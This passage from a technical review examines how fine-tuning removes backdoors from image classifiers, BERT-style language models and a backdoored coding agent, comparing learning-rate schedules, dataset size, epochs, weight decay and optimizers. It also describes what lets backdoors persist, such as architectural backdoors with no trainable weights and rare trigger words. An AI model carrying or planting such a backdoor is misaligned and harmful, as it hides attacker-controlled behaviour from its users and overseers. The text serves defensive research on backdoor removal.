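On a new task, the super-fine-tuning schedule also improved accuracy. After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the classifier with the Inputaware backdoor reached 93.7% accuracy with super-fine-tuning and 89.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. For BadNets, the attack success rate was 9.6% after three epochs of super-fine-tuning and 22.1% after 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary learning rate was probably too low for this task, since a model that has to learn new classes needs large changes anyway.

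The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning does not show that high peaks are essential, because the schedule also has a much larger cumulative learning rate (the learning rate summed over all updates). With 50,000 images and a batch size of 256, an epoch has 196 updates. The average rate in the first phase is about 0.05, so two epochs add up to about 20. Ordinary fine-tuning needs 100 epochs to reach the same sum at a rate of 0.001, and 1,000 epochs at 0.0001. The full ten epochs of high peaks add up to nearly 100. If the ordinary runs used 0.0001, they may have failed mainly because their cumulative learning rate was so small, so the paper's inconsistency about the rate affects how to interpret the comparison.

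Li, Bhagoji and colleagues chose a simpler schedule from work on text classifiers, called slanted triangular learning rates. In each round the rate rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 and then falls linearly back to 0. Their theorem, which holds for a simplified kind of loss, had suggested that a large initial rate removes backdoors faster. With this schedule, survivability was 0 in most of their tests across different poisoning rates and triggers, meaning that the backdoor's ASR did not stay above 50% for even one round.

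The best evidence that a schedule can reduce the loss of accuracy comes from CIFAR-10, where the model ended at 60% with a constant learning rate of 0.5 and at 91% with a triangular schedule that peaked at 0.5. The average rate of a triangular schedule is half its peak, so the cumulative learning rate was half that of the constant 0.5 run. It was still 25 times that of the usual constant rate of 0.01, yet the model lost only about one point of accuracy. The large steps earlier in the run therefore did little lasting harm once the rate had come down, and most of the damage at a constant 0.5 seems to come from ending the run at a rate too high for the model to settle.

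Neither paper establishes how high the peak learning rate has to be. Testing a constant moderate rate with the same cumulative sum as the triangular schedule would help to answer that, as would testing a rate that starts moderate and only decays. *REFIT* comes close to the second test, since its rate only falls.

### The cost when clean data are scarce

Chen and colleagues started fine-tuning at a learning rate of about 0.05, using SGD with a batch size of 100, and multiplied the rate by 0.9 every 500 updates. They stopped when training accuracy no longer improved, typically within 20 epochs. They counted removal as successful if the watermark's success rate fell below a threshold set from ten models without a watermark. The threshold was 20% on CIFAR-10, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 3% on ImageNet32, a collection of shrunken photographs from which they used 500 classes. All the fine-tuned models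 fell below the threshold for their dataset.

With 80% of the original training data, removing the watermark did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy rose from 93.2% to 93.5% for the CIFAR-10 model with a pattern watermark, triggered by the word "TEST" on an image, and from 73.8% to 74.2% for the CIFAR-100 model. Fine-tuning at the low learning rates used in earlier studies had left the watermark's success rate above 95%.

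The large learning rate reduced accuracy once there were fewer clean images. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the pattern watermark. The last two columns show results when the model had the same 20% of the data plus one of two aids.

| Dataset | Before removal | 50% of data | 20% of data | 20% and weight protection | 20% and self-labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
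| CIFAR-100 | 73.8 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet32 | 60.3 | 58.8 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 58.1 |

The accuracy loss grew with the number of classes, from about one point on CIFAR-10 to more than five on ImageNet32. Removing the watermark by fine-tuning still gave better accuracy than training from scratch. On CIFAR-100, a model trained from scratch on 20% of the data reached 56.7%, twelve points below the fine-tuned model.

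Part of the loss may come from the schedule. The rate falls after a fixed number of updates, so over the same number of epochs it falls less on a small dataset. Over 20 epochs on 80% of CIFAR-100, a rate that starts at 0.05 falls to about 0.009. With 20% of the data, it ends at about 0.033. If a high final rate caused much of the accuracy loss in the experiments of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, a faster decay might have recovered some accuracy for Chen and colleagues, perhaps without any other aid, but they do not report such a run.

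Their weight protection adapts a method called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of importance × (change in the weight)²

A weight's importance reflects how strongly the model's predictions on clean images depend on it, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty limits changes to weights that matter for ordinary images, while weights that serve mainly the watermark can still change. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the data, the penalty recovered about three of the five lost points of accuracy. It should help less with a backdoor that shares its weights with the ordinary task, because it would then protect the backdoor too.

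The second aid is a set of unlabelled images, which the watermarked model labels and the user adds to the fine-tuning data. Since these images do not contain the trigger, their labels pass on the model's ordinary behaviour but little of the watermark. Even when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned with only unlabelled STL-10 photographs, the CIFAR-10 model kept an accuracy of 92.5%.

When the user has a new task, the accuracy lost to a large learning rate depends on how good the starting model is. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked models for STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. The high-rate schedule gave 83.0% accuracy with a model pre-trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.1% for fine-tuning that made no attempt to remove the watermark. With a model pre-trained on ImageNet32, which had more useful knowledge to lose, the schedule gave 88.9% instead of 93.0%. Adding both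 aids raised this to 93.3%, which eliminated the loss.

*REFIT* still requires a careful choice of learning rate. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) retested it and found that an unsuitable rate either left much of the watermark in place or produced a model with low accuracy. Weight protection kept accuracy fairly high but did not guarantee removal. The paper proposes a competing method, which gave the researchers a reason to look for weaknesses in *REFIT*, but the finding is consistent with what Chen and colleagues saw when they doubled the rate. When data is limited, only a narrow range of rates may remove the watermark while preserving the classifier's accuracy.

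With a tenth of the clean data, Sha and colleagues had to raise the peak learning rate of super-fine-tuning from 0.1 to 0.3 to remove some backdoors, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the Blended attack fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. Users with the least data may therefore need the highest learning rate, even though they have the fewest images to recover the lost accuracy.

### One rate, several attacks

*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested plain fine-tuning on eight attacks with 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data. At a learning rate of 0.01, how well it worked depended on the attack. The ASR of BadNets fell from 95.0% to 1.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 90.0%. With the same settings, the ASR was still 96.1% for Blended, 78.4% for LF and 74.8% for SSBA, whose trigger differs from image to image.

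The same experiments also weaken the case for pruning before fine-tuning. In Lin and colleagues' tests, fine-pruning at the same learning rate left an average ASR of 54.7%, compared with 34.8% for fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning alone also had the lower average on two other image datasets and with a second network on CIFAR-10. Pruning helped against some attacks, such as WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the ASR was 1.1% with pruning and 17.1% without it. However, the tests did not show the general advantage that Liu and colleagues reported in 2018.

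Lin and colleagues then compared four learning rates in their own defence, which zeroes the weights that seem most involved in the backdoor and then fine-tunes for 20 epochs with a penalty on large gradients. The table gives the results in percent, as averages over the eight attacks and for Blended alone.

| Learning rate | Average accuracy | Average ASR | Blended: accuracy | Blended: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
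| Before the defence | 91.3 | 97.3 | 93.5 | 99.9 |
| 0.0001 | 91.8 | 15.4 | 92.9 | 29.3 |
| 0.001 | 92.5 | 7.1 | 92.9 | 15.2 |
| 0.01 | 91.7 | 2.2 | 91.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 79.4 | 6.7 | 74.8 | 0.6 |

For Blended, setting the weights to zero had already reduced the ASR to zero and accuracy to 82.7%, so the table shows how much of the backdoor came back while fine-tuning repaired the classifier. More of it came back at low learning rates. Raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.01 lowered accuracy by about one point and kept most of the backdoor from returning. Raising it further to 0.1 lowered accuracy by another 17 points but reduced the ASR by only two.

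The average ASR rises again at 0.1 mainly because of one attack, Trojan, whose ASR was 32.9% at that rate and 5.1% at 0.01. Its model classified only 73.8% of clean images correctly, so it may have assigned many triggered images to the attacker's label through general inaccuracy. The defender had 2,500 images, which gives about 200 updates in total at a batch size of 256. Sha and colleagues had that many in a single epoch on the full dataset, and their models had far more opportunity to recover from a rate of 0.1.

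*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that training a Llama model with eight billion parameters to remove one backdoor weakened others more as the learning rate rose. In *When the World Lies* (2026), the rate that removed the backdoor also badly damaged the controller. That study only compared separate rates, and did not test whether lowering the rate towards the end of the run would restore ordinary performance, as this did for the image classifiers of Li, Bhagoji and colleagues.

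## Do more epochs erase as much as more data?

A user who keeps the learning rate low to protect accuracy can still train for more updates, either by running more epochs on the same examples or by adding new examples. If only the number and size of the updates mattered, ten epochs on 5,000 examples would remove as much of a backdoor as one epoch on 50,000.

More epochs may erase less than more data, because an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it. In a classifier with two labels, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. At p = 0.6, this factor is 0.4. After a few epochs, p may reach 0.999, which makes the factor 0.001, or 400 times smaller. Under plain SGD, the updates shrink in proportion. Adam rescales small gradients, so its updates need not shrink as much, but they tend to point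 in less consistent directions and partly cancel out.

A backdoor should therefore weaken more slowly once the model has fitted its training data, and faster again if the model trains on new examples it still gets wrong. Few of the experiments hold the number of updates fixed, so for most of them we have to account for the difference in updates before comparing more epochs with more data.

### Repeating the same examples

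In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a backdoored BERT on Amazon reviews for 25 epochs and tested it after each one. Like NeuBA, their attack ties each trigger to a fixed internal output of the pretrained model. The model had nine triggers, including "serendipity", "Don Quixote" and the meaningless string "uw".

Shen and colleagues report how many copies of a trigger they had to insert at random positions to change the classifier's answer, instead of reporting the ASR. A rising count means the backdoor is fading.

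The number of insertions a trigger needs can't be converted directly into an ASR. In a separate comparison, six triggers planted with the paper's method needed an average of 2.1 insertions and had an average ASR of 78.3% with one trigger at the start of the text. The six triggers in a published NeuBA model averaged 5.8 insertions and an ASR of 31.0%. But one of those NeuBA triggers needed 4.4 insertions and still had an ASR of 98.7%, perhaps because it worked well at the start of a text and badly elsewhere.

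Over the 25 epochs, the count for most triggers rose early and then levelled off. Accuracy on clean reviews passed 94% in the first epoch and stayed between 94% and 95%, so it did not indicate how much of the backdoor remained. Shen and colleagues argue that extra epochs add no new information, and that nothing drives a converged model to change further.

A falling learning rate could produce the same curve. If the rate declined towards zero over the 25 epochs, the last updates were too small to change much, regardless of the data. The plateau is therefore consistent with the argument about information but does not prove it.

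Training for more epochs also had little effect on backdoors in image classifiers. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues retrained a network in rounds on slowly changing images and raised the number of epochs per round from 5 to 20. In most cases the backdoors then survived fewer rounds, but the improvement was very limited for four times the computation. They conclude that adding epochs is an inefficient and unstable way to remove a backdoor.

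This result is weaker than their own theory would suggest. They study a strongly convex loss, which has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point, and prove a bound of roughly this form:

distance from the clean optimum after T updates ≤ starting distance / T

The bound applies to an average over runs, and it holds if the backdoored model starts far enough from the optimum and the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of updates so far. Under these conditions, quadrupling the number of updates cuts the bound to a quarter, and enough repetition removes any backdoor.

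The loss of a real neural network has many low points, and a backdoored model may already be at one where the loss on clean images is low and the backdoor is intact. Li and colleagues suspect that extra epochs did so little because the weights were stuck near such a point. Small steps would not get them out, however many the user took. Large steps might, which would fit the much stronger effect of the learning rate in the same experiments.

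However, their measure may understate the benefit of extra epochs, because Li and colleagues followed each backdoor for at most 14 rounds. If every update removed the same share of the backdoor, one that lasted eight rounds with 5 epochs each would last only two with 20. But a backdoor that would have lasted 60 rounds with 5 epochs and 15 with 20 would score 14 both times.

How many epochs a backdoor survives also depends on how the attacker planted it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared three backdoors in VGG-11, an image classifier. The attacker trained the model on German traffic signs, and the user then fine-tuned it on a much smaller set of 3,158 Belgian ones. The trigger was a tiny checkerboard in the corner of the image. These attacks aim only to cause mistakes, so the researchers measured accuracy on triggered images,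 which rises as the backdoor fades.

The BadNets backdoor faded slowly over many epochs. A handcrafted backdoor, which the attacker creates by editing the weights of a finished model, disappeared after one epoch, perhaps partly because it was weaker to begin with. On CIFAR-10, before any fine-tuning, the trigger reduced accuracy to 10.1% with BadNets, about chance level, but only to 19.6% with the handcrafted backdoor.

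The slow decline of BadNets shows that repeating the same data can keep weakening a backdoor beyond the first epochs. The dataset has so few images that each epoch contains few updates, so this decline may correspond to the early rise in the count that Shen and colleagues saw before their plateau. Dataset size alone can make a survival curve plotted against epochs look slow or fast.

The third backdoor, which the paper introduces, did not fade at all. It is built into the network's structure instead of its weights. An extra connection leads from the input image to a late layer, where a fixed formula adds a large value to the layer's output if the image has black and white pixels close together. The formula has no trainable weights, so fine-tuning cannot change it.

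Later layers could learn to cancel the added value only if it appeared during training, but clean images almost never trigger it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that the network could learn to compensate for a cruder design that reacted to ordinary images. The refined version survived even when the user discarded all the weights and trained the network from scratch on a different dataset. Neither more epochs nor more clean data should help against such a backdoor.

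### Adding new examples

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned their backdoored BERT on random samples of between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews. For most triggers, the number of insertions hardly changed with small samples and began to rise at 128,000 reviews. By that size, the model had largely forgotten two of the triggers, "serendipity" and one of the emoticons. They describe the attack as neutralised at 512,000 reviews.

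Few users have that much labelled text. Shen and colleagues found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, contain fewer than 100,000 examples. A user with a typical dataset would therefore be on the flat part of the curve.

The experiment alone does not separate the effect of new data from the effect of more updates. If the number of epochs stayed the same, the run on 512,000 reviews had 512 times as many updates as the run on 1,000. The 25-epoch run allows a rough check. At the paper's default of 8,000 reviews, it processed 200,000 reviews, counting repeats, and the backdoor survived.

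How much this check shows depends on how many epochs the dataset-size experiment used. If it used one, the model trained on 128,000 reviews processed fewer reviews than the model in the 25-epoch run but still forgot some triggers severely, so the variety of the reviews is the likely cause. If it used three, the model processed 384,000 reviews, almost twice as many as in the 25-epoch run, and the number of updates could explain part of the difference. The plateau in the 25-epoch run makes that explanation less likely, unless a falling learning rate caused the plateau.

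Shen and colleagues caution that a larger sample also contains different reviews, which may push the weights in a different direction. With 8,000 reviews, "Don Quixote" needed nearly twice as many insertions as one of the emoticons, but with 16,000 the same emoticon needed far more than "Don Quixote". Small movements in the curve for a single trigger therefore mean little. The neutralisation at 512,000 reviews affected the whole attack, so it is much harder to attribute to the choice of sample.

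Li and colleagues kept the amount of training constant and varied the novelty of the data. They created the images for each round by altering one half of the original training set, so they could vary the strength of the alteration without adding images or epochs. When they rotated the MNIST digits further in each round, or changed the hue, brightness or saturation of the CIFAR-10 photographs more strongly, the backdoors disappeared sooner. So the same number of updates removed more of the backdoor when the images differed more from those the model was originally trained on.

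The ASR may also have dropped because the test images changed along with the training images, so in later rounds the trigger appeared on pictures unlike any that the attacker had used. Even without retraining, a model's ASR might have dropped somewhat, and a fair comparison would subtract that loss.

More data can remove a backdoor only if training changes the weights that hold it. Wei, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *LMSanitator*, planted Shen and colleagues' backdoor in RoBERTa-base and trained the model on different amounts of AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. As the training set grew, the ASR fell gradually with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed high with prompt-tuning. Prompt-tuning freezes the pretrained model and trains only additional parameters, about 0.01% to 3% as many as fine-tuning would train. The model can therefore learn its task from the extra articles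 without any change to the backdoored weights.

Wei and colleagues also examined the models' internal outputs after training on a dataset of 6,000 articles. The prompt-tuned model's outputs were still close to the fixed output the attacker had chosen, while the fine-tuned model's were already far from it. This dataset is much smaller than the 128,000 reviews at which most of the triggers in BERT began to weaken.

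The two results need not conflict. An internal output can move far from the value the attacker chose without crossing the boundary between two labels, and the attack then still works. The models also differ. In Shen and colleagues' tests on Amazon reviews, the trigger "uw" needed 1.07 insertions in BERT but 3.13 in RoBERTa. Wei and colleagues cite the BERT experiment as showing a sharp drop beyond 32,000 examples, while Shen and colleagues place the general decline at 128,000. Because models and triggers differ, neither number is a safe threshold for another user's model.

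Frequent exposure to a trigger word with ordinary labels during fine-tuning evidently did not erase the backdoor in a test by Shen and colleagues. They used nine common words as triggers and fine-tuned on 8,000 reviews. The word "the" occurred 40,124 times in those reviews and still needed only 1.72 insertions to activate the backdoor, while "useful" occurred 128 times and needed 3.46.

How relevant the trigger word was to the task had a clearer effect. In another test, the trigger "bad" needed 14.8 insertions after fine-tuning and "great" needed 8.4, while the neutral word "can" needed 2.1. Shen and colleagues suggest that training on sentiment changes how the model treats sentiment words but hardly affects other words. This may be why it took so many reviews to erase a trigger such as "serendipity".

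The counts for "bad" and "great" probably overstate the difference, though. Inserting "bad" makes a review more negative, which works against the attacker if the backdoor's label is "positive". Some of the 14.8 insertions may be due to this conflict instead of forgetting.

### Less data and a higher learning rate

Sha and colleagues found a much sharper dependence on dataset size with super-fine-tuning, their schedule of rising and falling learning rates. It reduced the ASR of the Blended backdoor to 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but the ASR was still 95.4% with 10%. Clean accuracy remained high at both sizes, so a user who could not measure the ASR would have had no sign that the backdoor had survived with the smaller set.

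A higher peak learning rate made up for the missing images, though it reduced accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-100, again with 10% of the data, the Blended attack's ASR was 98.8% with a peak of 0.1 and 0.4% with a peak of 0.3.

The jump from 4.4% to 95.4% could reflect a minimum amount of data, somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 images, or a minimum amount of training, because the larger dataset also gives more updates. At a batch size of 256, the ten epochs with high learning rates give about 400 updates with 10,000 images and 200 with 5,000.

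The schedule changes the learning rate over a set number of updates, which Sha and colleagues give as 500. If the rise from the lowest rate to the peak takes 500 updates, the ten epochs end before the rate peaks, at about 0.08 with 10,000 images and 0.04 with 5,000. If 500 updates cover a whole cycle of rise and fall, the numbers differ but the pattern is similar. The table gives the cumulative learning rate of the ten epochs under both readings, calculated from these settings.

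| Share of clean data | Peak rate | ASR of Blended | Cumulative rate if the rise takes 500 updates | Cumulative rate if the whole cycle takes 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 4.4% (CIFAR-10) | about 16 | about 23 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 95.4% (CIFAR-10), 98.8% (CIFAR-100) | about 4 | about 8 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.4% (CIFAR-100) | about 12 | about 24 |

Under either reading, halving the data cut the cumulative learning rate to roughly a third or a quarter, and the higher peak restored most or all of it. This calculation assumes that the high-rate phase kept its ten epochs when the dataset shrank. The backdoor survived only in the runs with the least training.

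If this explanation is right, a user with only 5,000 images may not need a peak of 0.3. Running 20 epochs of high rates with the peak kept at 0.1 would provide as many updates as ten epochs on 10,000 images, possibly with a smaller loss of accuracy. Repetition achieves little at a low learning rate, but it could work at a high one because large steps keep disturbing the model, so it makes new mistakes on familiar images and the gradients stay large. This is consistent with the watermark experiments of Chen and colleagues, which removed watermarks with a fifth of the training data by training repeatedly on the same images at high rates.

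### New and repeated data for a coding agent

The most direct comparison of new and repeated data is a 2026 experiment by Zhan and colleagues on a coding agent with seven billion parameters. In their main fine-tuning run, 3,000 updates on 5,000 recorded attempts at programming tasks reduced the ASR from 100% to 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same attempts, or about five more epochs, reduced it only to 17%.

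The slowdown is large. The first 3,000 updates cut the ASR to a fifth, and at the same average pace the next 3,100 would have reduced it to about 4%. A falling learning rate cannot explain the slowdown, because Zhan and colleagues kept the rate constant at 0.00005. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the BERT plateau that repeating the same data can erase only so much of a backdoor.

Two further runs started from a copy of the model saved near the end of this longer run, when the ASR was 17%. One continued training on the same attempts, and the other used 4,871 new attempts from 3,826 programming tasks that had not appeared earlier in the study.

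| Training data | Additional updates | ASR at the start | ASR at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 5,000 attempts | 3,100 | 20% | 17% |
| The original attempts, continued | 800 | 17% | 16% |
| 4,871 new attempts | 3,100 | 17% | 2% |

The second run on the original attempts is too short to compare fully with the run on the new ones. The first is a better match because it had the same number of updates, learning rate and batch size (8), and in both runs the model went through its dataset about five times. The two runs started at different points, 20% and 17%, but that gap is small compared with the gap between their results.

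Zhan and colleagues measured each ASR on the same 100 triggered inputs. The fall from 20% to 17% is therefore a difference of three inputs and could be chance, especially since the ASR also fluctuated during the main run. The fall from 17% to 2% is a difference of 15 inputs, which is hard to dismiss as noise in the test, although it comes from a single training run.

The new attempts also differed from the original ones in outcome. The agent had solved its task in all 5,000 original attempts but failed in all 4,871 new ones. A model trained only on successful attempts may assign lower probability to failed ones, because they can contain wrong turns and commands that a successful attempt would not. Less probable examples produce larger gradients, so failed attempts might have weakened the backdoor even if they had come from familiar tasks.

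Learning from failures could also make the agent worse at its job, and Zhan and colleagues do not establish that it remained useful after training on the new attempts. The attack depends on a correctly formed command, so an agent that made more errors in its commands would fail more often at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Some of the drop in ASR to 2% would then reflect a general loss of ability, not removal of the backdoor.

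Zhan and colleagues point out that their comparison does not isolate the effect of new data. Two further runs could separate the possible explanations. Training on new successful attempts would show the effect of new data alone, and training on failed attempts at the original tasks would show the effect of failure. Measuring how many programming tasks the agent still solves after each run would show whether the training had damaged its general ability.

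Even so, the run on new attempts removed most of the 17% that remained after more than 6,000 updates on the original data. It used the same learning rate of 0.00005, so the plateau was not the limit of what clean training could remove at that rate.

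## Do weight decay, batch size and the optimizer matter?

Kurita and colleagues changed the weight decay, the batch size and the optimizer once each while fine-tuning a RIPPLES-backdoored BERT model on SST-2. The table gives the label flip rate (LFR) and clean accuracy in percent.

| Change from the default settings | LFR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 92.3 |
| Weight decay of 0.00001 | 100 | 91.3 |
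| SGD instead of Adam | 100 | 91.4 |
| Batch size of 8 instead of 32 | 99.7 | 91.4 |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 instead of 0.00002 | 65.0 | 90.1 |

In these figures, only the learning rate appears to matter. Weight decay and SGD probably look irrelevant just because the changes were too small to disturb anything.

The LFR can also stay at 100% while a backdoor loses much of its strength, because a triggered review counts as flipped whether the model gives "positive" a probability of 51% or 100%.

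### How much weight decay shrinks the weights

AdamW's decay compounds from one update to the next. Leaving aside the changes that come from the loss, the effect over a whole run is:

share of the weight that remains ≈ exp(−decay factor × cumulative learning rate)

Kurita and colleagues' default run has about 6,300 updates and a cumulative learning rate of about 0.063. With a decay factor of 0.00001, weight decay shrinks each weight by about 0.6 millionths of its size over the run. A weight of 0.05 ends at 0.04999997, a change too small to affect either a backdoor or the classifier.

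A stronger decay factor would not have changed much. The default in PyTorch's *AdamW* is 0.01, a thousand times larger than the one used, and at BERT's low learning rates even that shrinks the weights by less than 0.1%.

Image classifiers train at much higher learning rates, so weight decay can matter more. *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on planting backdoors in image models, uses a typical decay factor of 0.0005 with SGD. The table uses that factor for two runs. One has about as many updates as 100 epochs on 2,500 images with a batch size of 256.

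| Run | Cumulative learning rate | Decay factor | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Kurita and colleagues' test | 0.063 | 0.00001 | 0.00006% |
| BERT, PyTorch's default decay | 0.063 | 0.01 | 0.06% |
| Image classifier, 1,000 updates at 0.01 | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.5% |
| Image classifier, 10,000 updates at 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 39% |

Momentum strengthens weight decay because SGD implementations usually add the decay to the gradient. A momentum of 0.9 multiplies the decay's effect by about ten. The weights then shrink by about 5% in the shorter image run and by over 99% in the longer one.

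In practice, the loss on clean images restores the weights that the ordinary task needs, so weight decay does not shrink them to zero. The loss does not restore weights that serve only the backdoor, so strong decay over a long run might remove a backdoor selectively. A defender with a few thousand images and a moderate learning rate benefits little from this.

The only recent comparison of decay strengths, the single runs in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, is too erratic to show whether stronger decay helps.

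### The same decay factor in different implementations

The calculation for BERT assumes decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights separately from the Adam step. Kurita and colleagues report only that they used Adam with a weight decay of 0.00001. If they instead added a penalty on large weights to the loss, the test was far more severe.

When weight decay is applied as a penalty on the loss, it becomes part of the gradient, which Adam then rescales. The penalty has little effect on a weight with large gradients from the task. But if the task produces no gradient for a weight, the penalty is the only gradient left, and Adam scales it up to almost a full step. This happens even when the decay factor is small, because the factor nearly cancels out in the rescaling.

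The embedding of a rare trigger word is in this position. Clean reviews almost never contain "cf", so its embedding gets almost no gradient during fine-tuning, as Kurita and colleagues point out. If one of the embedding's weights is 0.05, Adam can bring it to zero, since it can move the weight by up to 0.063 over the default run.

The outcome also depends on a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The weight shrinks almost to zero with PyTorch's default of 0.00000001, but loses about a third of its size if the constant is a hundred times larger. Decoupled decay would shrink it by less than a millionth.

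Hugging Face's early library for BERT uses decoupled weight decay (*Source code for pytorch_transformers.optimization*). If Kurita and colleagues used this library or a similar one, their weight-decay result is almost no evidence about backdoors. An LFR of 100% would be much stronger evidence if they used a penalty instead, because the backdoor would have survived heavy damage to the trigger's embedding.

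Their clean accuracy fell by one point with weight decay, which is hard to attribute to a shrinkage of less than a millionth. The drop could come from a penalty or from variation between training runs.

Kurita and colleagues repeated the default experiment five times with different trigger positions, and clean accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points. But each sentence in the SST-2 test accounts for about 0.1 points, so all five classifiers must have classified the same number of sentences correctly. That would be surprising if the user's fine-tuning had differed between repeats, so the small spread is a poor estimate of the noise in the other runs.

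The difference is easy to overlook in code because PyTorch's AdamW runs the same function as Adam with one switch changed. A third form, called independent decay, does not multiply the decay by the learning rate. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026), a study of ordinary training, uses this form. With a factor of 0.00001, independent decay would shrink the weights by up to 6% over 6,300 updates. If a paper reports only the decay factor, the strength of the decay is therefore uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

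### SGD at a learning rate chosen for Adam

Kurita and colleagues give no separate learning rate for SGD, so they presumably kept 0.00002. At that rate, Adam can move each weight by up to about 0.00002 per update, but an SGD step shrinks with the gradient, and individual gradients in a large model are tiny.

BERT-base has about 110 million weights. If the whole gradient has a length of 1 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), a typical entry is about 0.0001. At a learning rate of 0.00002, an SGD step then changes a typical weight by about 0.000000002, a ten-thousandth of the largest Adam step. Momentum of 0.9 would narrow the gap to a factor of about a thousand.

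The SGD run may therefore have left most of BERT almost unchanged, which would explain why the backdoor survived. The clean accuracy of 91.4% doesn't rule this out, because the attacker had already trained the model on the same sentiment task. Even if the user added a new output layer, that layer could have learned to classify sentiment from the existing internal outputs with little change to the rest of the network.

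Comparing optimizers fairly requires a suitable learning rate for each. In one comparison, *BackWeak* sets Adam's rate at 0.000001 and SGD's at 0.0001, a hundred times higher, to make the step sizes similar. In the language-model experiments of Srećković and colleagues, the ratio was about 250. By that ratio, the SGD equivalent of Kurita and colleagues' default learning rate would be around 0.005. But neither ratio is reliable for other models, because gradient sizes differ.

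The batch size can also change which optimizer looks better. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* tuned the learning rate and momentum at each of several batch sizes, for an image model and a language model. SGD had the advantage with small batches and Adam with large ones, with or without weight decay. One set of these experiments took 48 runs for SGD alone, while Kurita and colleagues' comparison used only one SGD run.

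No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made such a comparison for backdoor removal. *BackWeak* is about planting a backdoor, and recent work on removal usually uses one optimizer. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, for example, uses only Adam.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses only SGD (learning rate 0.01, momentum 0.9) and fine-tunes only the fully connected layers that hold the backdoor. After 20 epochs on about 500 CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate (ASR) was still above 99% in two of the networks but had dropped from 93.5% to 40.3% in ResNet-18. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, ResNet-18's ASR dropped to 3.1%. Someone who compared SGD on one network with Adam on another could easily mistake differences this large between networks for an effect of the optimizer.

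### Batch size and the cumulative learning rate

Kurita and colleagues' batch-size test is more informative than the other two because it quadrupled the number of updates, which is a large change. The LFR fell by only 0.3 points, or about one review.

The ceiling on the LFR could hide some weakening at the default learning rate. But both batch sizes were also run at the higher learning rate, where the LFR was well below 100% and could still fall. The table lists the four runs by cumulative learning rate.

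| Learning rate | Batch size | Updates | Cumulative learning rate | LFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 32 | about 6,300 | 0.063 | 100 |
| 0.00005 | 32 | about 6,300 | 0.16 | 65.0 |
| 0.00002 | 8 | about 25,100 | 0.25 | 99.7 |
| 0.00005 | 8 | about 25,100 | 0.63 | 63.1 |

The cumulative learning rate alone did not determine how much of the backdoor survived. It rises from each row to the next, but the LFR falls, climbs back almost to 100% and falls again. The two runs at a learning rate of 0.00002 have nearly identical LFRs, and so do the two at 0.00005, although the cumulative rate differs fourfold within each pair.

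Summing the squares of the learning rates, which gives large steps more weight, predicts the results better, but still poorly. It puts all four runs in the right order. Between the second and third runs in that order, though, the sum grows by a factor of only 1.6 while the LFR drops by 35 points. Between the third and fourth, the sum quadruples and the LFR drops by two points. Step size predicts these results better than any total over the run.

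This test covers one attack on one dataset, and two of its four runs are at or near the ceiling. The amount of training may still matter in other settings. In Sha and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the cumulative learning rate remained a plausible explanation for why the same schedule failed on a smaller dataset. Perhaps the steps must be large enough to weaken a backdoor at all, and once they are, the number of steps also matters.

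### Sharpness-aware minimization

Another way to get larger changes from clean data is to alter how the optimizer computes the gradient. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) avoids the tiny gradients of a model that already fits its clean examples by using the gradient at a nearby point where the model does worse. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of clean examples.
2. Temporarily move the weights in the direction that raises the loss, up to a limit called ρ.
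3. Compute the gradient again at the moved weights, on the same batch.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with this second gradient.

The method is named after sharp minima, points where the loss is low but rises steeply a short distance away. At such a point, the second gradient is much larger than the first and moves the model towards flatter regions. Each update requires a second gradient computation, which roughly doubles the computing time.

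Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, adapted SAM to backdoor removal and called the result FT-SAM. They had noticed that the neurons whose output changes most when the trigger appears also tend to have large weights. FT-SAM therefore moves large weights further in the second step:

temporary change in a weight = ρ × weight² × gradient / length of the vector of |weight| × gradient

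With equal gradients, a weight twice as large moves four times as far. The limit ρ caps the combined relative change across the whole network, so with ρ = 2 and the 11 million or so weights of PreAct-ResNet18, a typical weight moves by less than 0.1% of its size.

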